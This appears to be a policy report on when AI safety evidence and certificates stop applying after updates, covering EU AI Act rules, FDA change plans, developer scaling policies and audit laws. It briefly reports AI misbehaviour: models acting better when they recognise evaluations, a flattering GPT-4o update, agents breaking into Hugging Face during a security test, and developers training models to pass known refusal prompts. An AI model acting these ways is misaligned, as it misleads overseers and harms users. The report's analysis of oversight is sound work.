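Most updates change only part of a system. If the chain has recorded which parts each piece of evidence depends on, it can keep the evidence that depends only on unchanged parts. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a standard record for each safety claim, containing the property, a description, the measurement method, the result, the evidence and the conditions. The evidence includes a hash of the file the claim is about, so a program can detect a change to the file and stop a release until the claim has new support.

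Lee and colleagues propose extending this kind of record-keeping beyond the developer. One tool would update the safety case whenever new test results arrive, another would let a government body or accredited outsider check it, and a registry would keep the approved versions so that people could trace what changed between them.

The pharmacy chain's assistant illustrates how this might work. It consists of Heron 3's weights, a system prompt, an input filter that blocks some requests, and a database of maximum doses. The percentages in this example are invented.

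| Claim | Depends on | New filter, same weights | New weights, same filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Without the filter, the model answers at least 80% of excessive-dose requests safely | weights, prompt, database | stands | reopens |
| 2. The filter blocks at least 95% of those requests | filter | reopens | stands |
| 3. The filter blocks at most 1% of ordinary questions | filter | reopens | stands |
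| 4. With the filter, at most 1% of excessive-dose requests get an unsafe answer | weights, prompt, database, filter | reopens | reopens |
| 5. The maximum doses in the database are up to date | database | stands | stands |
| 6. The assistant is acceptably safe for the website | claims 1 to 5 | reopens | reopens |

When the chain installs a new filter, it doesn't have to repeat the expensive test of the model alone. It can test claims 2 and 3 by running labelled requests through the filter, without a pharmacist reading the answers. Brae Labs' original 97% doesn't support claim 1, because Brae Labs measured it with the developer's filter in place. That score applies to the model and filter together, so it needs replacing when the filter changes.

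Claim 4 needs its own test because the requests that get past a filter may be the ones the model handles worst. A new filter that blocks more excessive-dose requests can therefore make the assistant less safe. If it lets through 3% of them instead of 5%, but the model gives unsafe answers to 80% of those instead of 20%, the share of all excessive-dose requests answered unsafely rises from 1% to 2.4%.

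Zhao proposes rules for calculating a combined system's properties from those of its parts, but these need the same caution. In one example, two image classifiers with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. But the pair could score as low as 0.4. This would happen if the classifiers made their mistakes on different images, leaving both right on only 40% of images, and the vote went to the wrong answer whenever they disagreed.

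The table is also only as reliable as its second column. If the new filter rewrites suspicious requests instead of blocking them, the model receives text that the test for claim 1 didn't include, so the test result no longer describes what happens on the website. If the cloud company replaces the weights without telling the chain, every hash on the chain's own computers will still match. A cautious chain would rerun a small regression suite over the whole system even when its records show that most claims still stand.

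The mathematical guarantees may be most useful for parts like the filter. A filter can be a single trained layer on top of a frozen language model, much like the hate-speech detectors that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated. If the filter's developer calculated a safe region that preserves the blocking rate and kept the update inside it, the chain could keep claim 2 without a new test, at the confidence level the developer certified. The chain would still have to test claims 3 and 4.

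## When do laws and standards say that a certificate no longer applies?

The pharmacy chain can decide for itself which of its claims to reopen after an update, but a law or standard usually determines when an official certificate stops applying. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and security software have tried four rules. A certificate may cover one exact version, last until somebody makes a substantial change, also cover later changes that an authority approved in advance, or expire on a fixed date. Most regimes combine at least two of these rules.

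A strict rule forces people to retest systems that are as safe as before, while a lenient one lets systems keep their certificates after they have become less safe.

### One exact version

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body issues a certificate that lists the exact version and settings. A certificate for version 1.0 does not cover version 1.0.1, even if the only change is one bug fix. A customer who is allowed to run only certified software may therefore have to choose between keeping the certified version and installing the latest security patch.

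The scheme eases this problem through assurance continuity. The developer writes an impact analysis report, which lists every change since the certified version and explains how each one affects the original evidence. If the certification body agrees that the effects on security are minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's record. If it finds a major change, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again, though it can reuse results for the unchanged parts. Because the report starts from the certified version and not from the previous update, small changes made over several updates have to be considered together.

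All this requires the developer to trace the effects of a change. A programmer who fixes the function that reads dates can usually show that the encryption code hasn't changed. But further training of Heron 3 may change most of its weights at once, and nobody can identify the ones that handle questions about painkillers. An impact analysis would therefore work much better for a new filter or system prompt than for a retrained model.

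### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system must be reassessed depends on how much it has changed. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. This assessment checks the system against requirements for accuracy, data quality and human oversight, among others.

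Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system is on the market or in use. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change must either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose:

> substantial modification = not foreseen **and** (compliance affected **or** purpose changed)

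The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification, even if the current user goes on using the system. The Act's preamble seems to set a lower bar, since *Recital 128* calls a new assessment appropriate after a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The difference matters because a provider would have to do much of the retesting just to know that a change had affected compliance.

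CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition of "substantial modification" to hypothetical cases. CERRE is a think tank, and its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the project behind the paper. In the main case, a retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't account for them.

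The paper's four variants are much harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- It retrains the system every so often on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift results between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

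The third variant looks the least likely to count, since a vendor that builds a control panel has presumably foreseen that customers will use it. But the vendor may have assessed only the default settings. The fourth variant covers anyone who moves from Heron 3 to Heron 3.1. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so a large drop in accuracy could clearly affect compliance. But the definition isn't limited to harmful effects, and it is unclear whether a large improvement counts too. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

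For most of the uses that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It therefore also judges whether a change it made to the system was substantial and, if so, reassesses the system. An outside assessor, called a notified body, is mainly involved in assessing some biometric systems and products that already need outside approval under other EU laws. If a notified body has issued a certificate under the Act's procedure, Annex VII requires the provider to report any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

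A customer can also take over the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system. The retailer in CERRE's main case would probably do so. Since the European Union's 2026 amendments, the original provider has to help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving targeted access for testing. This could save the retailer from rebuilding the evidence from scratch.

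### When the EU rules begin to apply

The amending law, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the text of the Act, shows that the law replaced part of Article 43 but not the paragraph on substantial modification. The law also postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the EU laws in Annex I.

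Older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor lawfully puts a recruitment tool on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool after 2 December without a conformity assessment, because the date of the first unit sold applies to all later units of that type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption is reasonable for a machine that stays the same for years, but it gives vendors of software with monthly updates a reason to describe each update as insignificant or to leave a known weakness unfixed.

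### Accumulated changes and the Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft's type certificate approves a design. Under US rules, a manufacturer that changes the design can apply for an amended certificate unless the change is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again. If a change is significant, the areas it affects generally have to meet current safety standards, but unaffected areas can stay under older ones.

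The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX fifty years later as an amendment to that certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. During development, Boeing raised the limit on this movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to lower speeds. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

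The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in October 2019 that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. The panel recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft.

The amended certificate was only part of the problem, since a new certificate would not have helped if the FAA had received the same incomplete analysis of MCAS. But the case shows how a series of separately justified changes can produce an aircraft that nobody has examined as a whole. The same can happen to the pharmacy chain's assistant if one team approves a new filter and another approves a new system prompt. Retesting the whole assistant after each change would guard against this.

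### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device together with some of its future versions. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

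Suppose a company sells software that finds signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new scanners. It may release a retrained version without applying to the FDA again only if that version finds at least 92% of the strokes in 1,000 test scans that the developers have never seen, with no more false alarms than before. If the company wants the software to look for tumours too, it has to apply again, because that changes the device's intended use.

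With such a plan, the FDA approves a procedure for changing the device as well as a version of it. US law also guards against gradual drift. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the marketed device has changed under such a plan, they must use the version from before those changes for the comparison.

The EU's definition of substantial modification has a similar effect, because it excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. Article 43 also specifically exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined those changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically between a broad initial assessment, which takes more work at the start but leaves room for updates, and a narrow one,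 which passes more of the burden of reassessment to others later.

A change approved in advance for one system can still cause trouble for another. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds. A's vendor retrains it on a larger, more recent group of patients, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people.

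Suppose System C watches patients closely if A rates their risk above 6%. After an update, A rates one man's risk at 5% instead of 8%, so C raises alarms for him less readily. The new rating may be more accurate, but C's vendor chose the 6% limit to suit the old ratings, so C could now miss a deterioration it would have caught before. The update to A probably isn't a substantial modification, and B and C haven't changed, so the definition doesn't clearly require a test of the whole chain.

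Advance approval also requires someone to know what will change. The pharmacy chain can't describe the changes in Heron 3.1 before the developer has made them. It could instead specify an acceptance test and switch to any successor that passes. That would be a sensible internal rule, but the FDA expects a plan to describe specific changes, so a similar regulator would be unlikely to accept a plan that covers whatever the developer releases next.

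### Expiry dates

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a notified body's certificate to four years for the uses in Annex III and five for products under Annex I. The body can extend the certificate after a reassessment, each time by up to the same limit. The body must suspend, withdraw or restrict it earlier if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the fault by a deadline.

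When a provider assesses its own recruitment system, no notified body issues a certificate, so these time limits do not apply. The assessment has no expiry date and can remain in use until the system undergoes a substantial modification.

Four years is also a long time for a language model. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat went through ten releases in nineteen months, and at that rate a four-year certificate would span about 25 releases. An expiry date can't replace a rule about changes, but it forces a review even if the provider failed to record a change, or if the system stayed the same while attackers and the medicines regulator's dose limits changed. Common Criteria uses dates for a similar reason, and normally moves certified products to an archive after five years.

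### Who becomes responsible for a modified general-purpose model

General-purpose models such as Heron 3 don't fit the high-risk rules well, because they have no single intended purpose to assess. The AI Act puts separate duties on their providers, including documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment. Someone who modifies such a model may also become a provider.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens only if a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. The European Commission's *General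 FAQ* simplifies this and presents the one-third threshold as the test.

Training computation is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, if the modifier doesn't know the original model's training computation and can't estimate it, the substitute threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for the rest.

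Suppose Heron 3 has 300 billion weights and took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the threshold is 10²⁵. The pharmacy chain fine-tunes it on customer letters containing 10 million tokens. A common estimate of the computation is six operations per weight per token:

> 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The chain could repeat this more than 500,000 times before reaching the threshold. But the amount of computation indicates very little about how much safety a modification removes. Llama 2 complied with far more harmful requests after a quantization process that included training on harmless conversations.

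The Commission chose the threshold to decide who has a provider's duties, not to measure whether old test results still hold. Treating every business that fine-tunes a model as a model developer would be excessive. Even a modifier above the threshold has duties only for the modification itself, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). But below the threshold, the chain has no duty as a model provider to repeat the safety tests, however badly the fine-tuned copy behaves.

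The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick explains that anything the developer does to a model after the large initial training run is part of that model's life cycle and never creates a new model. Heron 3.1 would therefore legally be the same model as Heron 3 if the developer built it from the same run, even if it behaves quite differently. For the most powerful models, a voluntary code covers updates instead.

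### Updating a Model Report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, completed in July 2025, offers developers one way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it commit to assessing systemic risks before release and explaining in a Model Report to the AI Office why they consider those risks acceptable. The report must also list conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

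The developer has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". Besides changes to the weights, the Code's examples include access to new tools, more computation while the model answers, a material change in how people use it, and serious incidents with the same or a similar model. If a developer deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but it doesn't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

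Unusually, the developer may also have to update the report if new evidence emerges that the original tests were poor guides to real use, even though the model has not changed. OpenAI's finding that its models heed warnings less often in an evaluation than in real work is the kind of evidence that could require such an update. A rule that covered only modifications to the model would not require one.

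Under the Code, a developer also has to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, behaviour and means of acting haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, and models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

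### A large model and its smaller sibling

The "similarly safe or safer" rule lets a developer rely on work it has done for another model, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, though one that was on the market before the Code was published can qualify without it. The developer must also know the reference model well enough and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

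Developers make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. Suppose Heron 3 qualifies as a reference model and its developer trains a smaller, cheaper model, Heron 3 Mini. Mini must meet three conditions to count as similarly safe or safer on biological weapons.

1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about. If both models run only on the developer's servers, this may be true. If the developer releases Mini's weights for download, it probably isn't, because people could train Mini's refusals away on their own computers.
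2. Mini scores no higher than Heron 3 on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that doesn't materially raise the risk. A smaller model will often pass. Say Heron 3 scores 70% on general questions and 40% on the biology test, while Mini scores 58% and 33%.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

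The third condition is the one that could catch a dangerous sibling model. Suppose Heron 3 refuses 97% of requests for help with a biological weapon and gives usable help in 40% of the rest, or 1.2% of all cases. Mini, the less capable model, refuses only 80% and gives usable help in 33% of the rest, or 6.6% of all cases. Mini then gives dangerous help more than five times as often as Heron 3.

If the developer knows Mini's refusal rate, Mini fails the third condition. But the benchmarks in the second condition measure only capabilities, so a developer could run them without learning the refusal rate. The Code does require a wide enough safety margin where information is missing. In the compression studies, refusal rates sometimes fell sharply while quality scores held steady, so a careful developer has good reason to measure Mini's refusals before claiming the exemption.

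Under the exemption, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk, and if Mini passes for every risk, the developer also avoids the six-monthly updates. The developer still has to justify the comparison in Mini's Model Report. If Heron 3 later stops qualifying as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

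The rule also seems to prevent long chains of comparison, in which each generation could add a small, permitted increase in risk to the last. A reference model released since the Code must have completed the full assessment, so if Mini had skipped part of its assessment, it ordinarily couldn't become the reference for an even cheaper model.

### The developers' own triggers

Leading developers also have their own rules for when to reassess their models. Through 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment of a new model if its effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) was at least four times that of the last model to undergo one, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0, from February 2026, relies instead on Risk Reports that cover the company's models together and appear every three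 to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it commits to explaining how the analysis changes.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards don't address. Examples include agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and smaller updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. Another is a significant change in deployment, such as releasing the weights, that makes an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable.

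Both companies look mainly for increases in dangerous capabilities. That makes sense for catastrophic risks, but a model can become less safe in other ways without triggering a new assessment. For example, the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users brought no obvious increase in dangerous capabilities. Each company also decides for itself whether its trigger has been met, and can change the trigger.

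### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing phrases such as "material change" with measurable triggers, each with its own consequence. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

A capability trigger would require a full re-evaluation if an update moved benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly changed how often the model refused a fixed set of safety prompts, or gave the model a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require the provider to update its documentation if answers to a large set of prompts had shifted beyond a calibrated limit, even if the model's name had not changed. A component trigger would require the provider to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, routing or tools.

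The proposal would deal with several problems that a compute threshold misses. If the chain's fine-tuned Heron 3 refused far fewer dangerous requests, that change would count regardless of the size of the training run. However, Abraham and Bucknall designed the triggers for models on a provider's own servers and leave downloadable models for later work. Flattery would also be harder to catch. If the GPT-4o update left refusals and benchmark scores unchanged, as it may have, it could have set off only the drift trigger, and OpenAI would have had to revise its documentation but not repeat its safety tests.

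How low to set the limits depends on how much work the extra assessments would take. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a summary of research by the nonprofit The Future Society, reviews 143 updates by five developers from October 2023 to January 2025. It classifies 61.1% of them as potentially raising systemic risk, a category that includes new features and wider availability as well as new abilities, and only 4.8% as mainly improving safety or security. Fully assessing every update that potentially raised risk would have meant about one assessment per developer per month. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations of a systemic risk, so evaluators would have been working almost continuously. The Future Society recommends full assessments for updates that expand what a model can do or where people can use it,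 and simplified ones or none for minor improvements.

A fixed limit also encourages developers to optimise for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. If the capability trigger uses 500 known prompts, a developer can train the model to keep refusing those 500 while it refuses fewer dangerous requests in general. A developer can also keep each update just under the limit. If the limit is five percentage points and the tester compares each version only with the one before, three updates could each lower the refusal rate by four points, or twelve in total, without setting off the trigger. Comparing every version with the last fully evaluated one, as Common Criteria does, would solve the second problem but not the first.

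Abraham and Bucknall raise this objection. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, and accept that this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Secret prompts also have a drawback, because an honest developer can't check before release whether an update will require a new evaluation. The problem affects the component trigger less, since there is no score to optimise, but a provider could still conceal a change to its system prompt, and outsiders would have trouble proving it.

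The test in the Code of Practice is whether the old justification still holds, not whether a fixed limit has been crossed. This test is harder to evade with a well-chosen score, but the company that wants to release the update is the first to apply it. A regulator could combine the two approaches by publishing limits that always trigger a new evaluation when crossed, and also requiring one whenever there are other good reasons.

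| Regime | What it covers | Trigger | Who decides | What must be redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version of a product in stated settings | Any change to the product | Certification body | Impact analysis, plus a new evaluation if the change is major |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system for a stated purpose | Unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Provider, or the notified body that issued the certificate | Conformity assessment |
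| EU AI Act, notified bodies' certificates | The certified system | Four or five years at most | Notified body, at the provider's request | Reassessment |
| EU guidelines for modifiers | A modified general-purpose model | Significant change, presumed above a third of the original training computation | Modifier at first, then the Commission | A provider's duties, for the modification only |
| EU Code of Practice | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Justification materially undermined, or six months for the most capable models | Developer, with a report to the AI Office | Risk assessment and Model Report, except parts that still apply |
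| FDA change control plan | A medical device and its planned changes | Change outside the plan | Manufacturer at first, then the FDA | New application if the change is significant |
| Aircraft type certificate | A design | Change to the design | FAA | Proof that affected areas comply, to current standards if the change is significant |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | The company's models together | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Anthropic | Risk Report, or an analysis of what has changed |
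| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A new or updated deployment | Plausible chance of a dangerous capability that existing safeguards don't address | OpenAI | Capability and safeguard assessments |
| Proposal by Abraham and Bucknall | A model on a provider's servers | Shift in capability or refusals, drift in answers, or a changed component | Depends on who sets and checks the limits | Full evaluation, documentation or disclosure respectively |

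## Should the certificate be given to the developer instead of the model?

A certificate for Heron 3 loses value as Heron 3 changes, whatever the rule for when it lapses. An inspector could avoid this problem by examining the developer instead of the model: how it tests new versions, who can stop a release, and what it does when something goes wrong. If those arrangements are sound today, they will probably still be sound when Heron 3.1 comes out.

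### The case for certifying the developer

Companies usually change their procedures less often than their models. DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name deepseek-chat about six times a year, so customers could learn something about six models from a yearly audit of how it prepares releases. A test of any one of those models would be out of date in about two months.

An audit of the developer can also cover models that no customer uses. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A certificate for ChatGPT would not have covered those agents. The break-in shows that a developer's models can cause harm before they are sold. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that it was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four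 firms*.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against "abstraction errors", in which people test one component and draw conclusions about the whole organisation. In their view, risk comes from how software, computing hardware and governance interact. A model can pass every safety test and still do great damage if the company fails to stop thieves from copying its weights.

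Good procedures also govern updates. In March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update, an auditor who had asked OpenAI which faults could block a release might have noticed that flattery was not one of them.

Suppose one in five of the versions a developer prepares is unsafe, and it releases every version its checks don't stop. If the checks catch 90% of unsafe versions, 2.4% of its releases are unsafe, compared with 11% if they catch only half. Over ten releases, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 22% with the better checks and 69% with the weaker ones. Knowing which developer has the better checks therefore helps a buyer judge versions that don't exist yet.

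### Why sound procedures are not enough

The careful developer still has a 22% chance of releasing an unsafe version, and the audit doesn't show which version that would be. The pharmacy chain can reduce its risk by also testing the version it wants to install. A pass on the test used earlier, which passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, would cut the chance that this version is unsafe from 2.4% to about 0.6%. The improvement would be smaller if the test tended to miss the same faults as the developer's own checks.

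The calculation also assumes that an auditor can tell checks that catch 90% of unsafe versions from checks that catch half. An auditor can't learn this from reading the procedures. Someone has to test models to measure how often the checks catch real faults. If a model recognises evaluations and behaves better in them, a developer could follow a good procedure exactly and still release an unsafe model. An auditor who only checked whether OpenAI's staff had followed the procedure for the flattering version of GPT-4o might have found nothing wrong.

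The developer's controls also do not apply to everyone who changes the model. If a cloud company compresses Heron 3, or the pharmacy chain fine-tunes it, the changed model may never go through the developer's checks.

Buyers can easily read too much into a certificate for an organisation, as website visitors did with TRUSTe's seal. The usual comparison with accountancy makes this more likely. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, likens AI auditors to the firms that assure investors that Apple's quarterly figures are true. But for large listed companies in the United States, accountants examine both the yearly accounts and the controls that produce them. An AI audit limited to controls resembles only the second part of that work, so the comparison supports auditing the models as well as the developer's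 controls.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

The best-known AI certificate of this kind follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a standard for AI management systems that independent bodies can use for testing and certification. A management system here is a set of policies, responsibilities and routines, not software.

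To qualify, an organisation decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. It then writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and the effects of its AI systems on people, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with yearly checks.

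The standard contains no benchmark and no maximum rate of unsafe answers. Heron 3's developer could set a target of 90% safe answers to medical questions, test every version against it and qualify, as could a competitor with a target of 99%. An auditor might check Heron 3's test records to see whether the developer had followed its own rules, but that would not confirm the 97%.

The certificate is still useful to the pharmacy chain as evidence that somebody at the developer is responsible for testing updates and recording the results. The chain should check that the certificate's scope includes the team that makes Heron 3, and then ask the developer for the results.

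### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose much deeper audits, in which an auditor would check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit if there are more audits. According to the paper, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

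Its main device is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Feasibility and recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
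| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The non-public information could include a model's internals, its training process, how the company allocates its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. How much of this an auditor sees depends on the level and on the audit's scope. A few auditors might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

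At AAL-1, Heron 3's developer might give its test logs to the auditor. The auditor could check the arithmetic and repeat some tests, but might never learn of a failed run that the developer had left out. At AAL-2, the auditor would have more ways to discover the omission, such as comparing the logs with internal records.

The levels measure how much confidence readers can have in an audit's findings, not how safe the company is. A company could get a damning report from an AAL-2 audit. If developers start advertising "AAL-2", many buyers will probably mistake it for a higher safety grade than AAL-1.

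### What California and Illinois require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Both define a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" that are needed to comply with state law.

From 2029, the first law (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The auditor must sign and date a report that states the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in access. The law does not require the auditor to name the versions examined.

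The second law creates a voluntary higher tier. Auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks can apply to become Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls that phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. It also reports that Newsom has since ordered the agency to set up both schemes during 2027.

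California's legislators first proposed certifying the model. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), early drafts would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and applications, and decertify those that fell short. A developer sued over an injury would have had a defence if the model was certified when the injury occurred. A later draft replaced this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. A California State Assembly analysis of another version still described an audit of the system or model. Only a late amendment changed the subject of the audit from the system's safety to the developer's controls.

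Under the early drafts, courts would have faced the hard question of whether the model that caused an injury was still the one the private body had certified. The final law avoids that question but puts injured people at a disadvantage. If Heron 3.1 recommended a fatal dose to a customer, the developer could show the court a clean audit of its controls from before Heron 3.1 existed, and the judge would have to decide how much the audit revealed about the model.

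The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It applies to developers with yearly revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety rules and assesses its internal controls in detail. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, but it can forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

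The Illinois rules cover internal use as well as products, but they concern catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk that an assistant gives one customer dangerous advice about painkillers is outside that definition.

None of the three laws ties an audit to a model version. The Illinois law links them indirectly, because it requires developers to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the yearly audit checks whether they did. The largest developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in that report. However, each developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and the auditor may not discover a missing report until months after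 customers started using the model.

### Assessing a system while it changes

Another possibility is to keep assessing both the developer and its models. Brecker and colleagues studied why this might be necessary by interviewing 26 people who build, assess or research AI systems. The interviews took place between August and November 2022, so they largely predate experience with products like ChatGPT.

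Drawing on the interviews, the researchers distinguish systems that change by accident, through updates, or by design because they keep learning in use. They also describe an earlier case in which the change began outside the system. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, used an algorithm to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. In March 2020 the algorithm's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% because the pandemic had suddenly changed people's shopping habits. An auditor who looked only for software changes would have missed this, but weekly checks of a sample of its suggestions could have caught it quickly.

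The interviews also showed that assessors find it hard to tell desired changes from undesired ones, and can assess systems continuously only to a limited extent. Monitoring might show that Heron 3 has started refusing more questions about medicines, but a pharmacist would have to judge whether that makes it safer or just less useful.

Brundage and colleagues suggest examining different parts of a company on different schedules. Auditors would study governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in a model's behaviour or configuration. Each finding would come with explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer held. Heron 3's 97% would lapse when the old filter was replaced, but a finding that two pharmacists must approve every new filter could stand until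 the next yearly audit.

This seems the best of the proposals because it gives each finding an expiry condition suited to its subject. It also requires people with continuing access to the company.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

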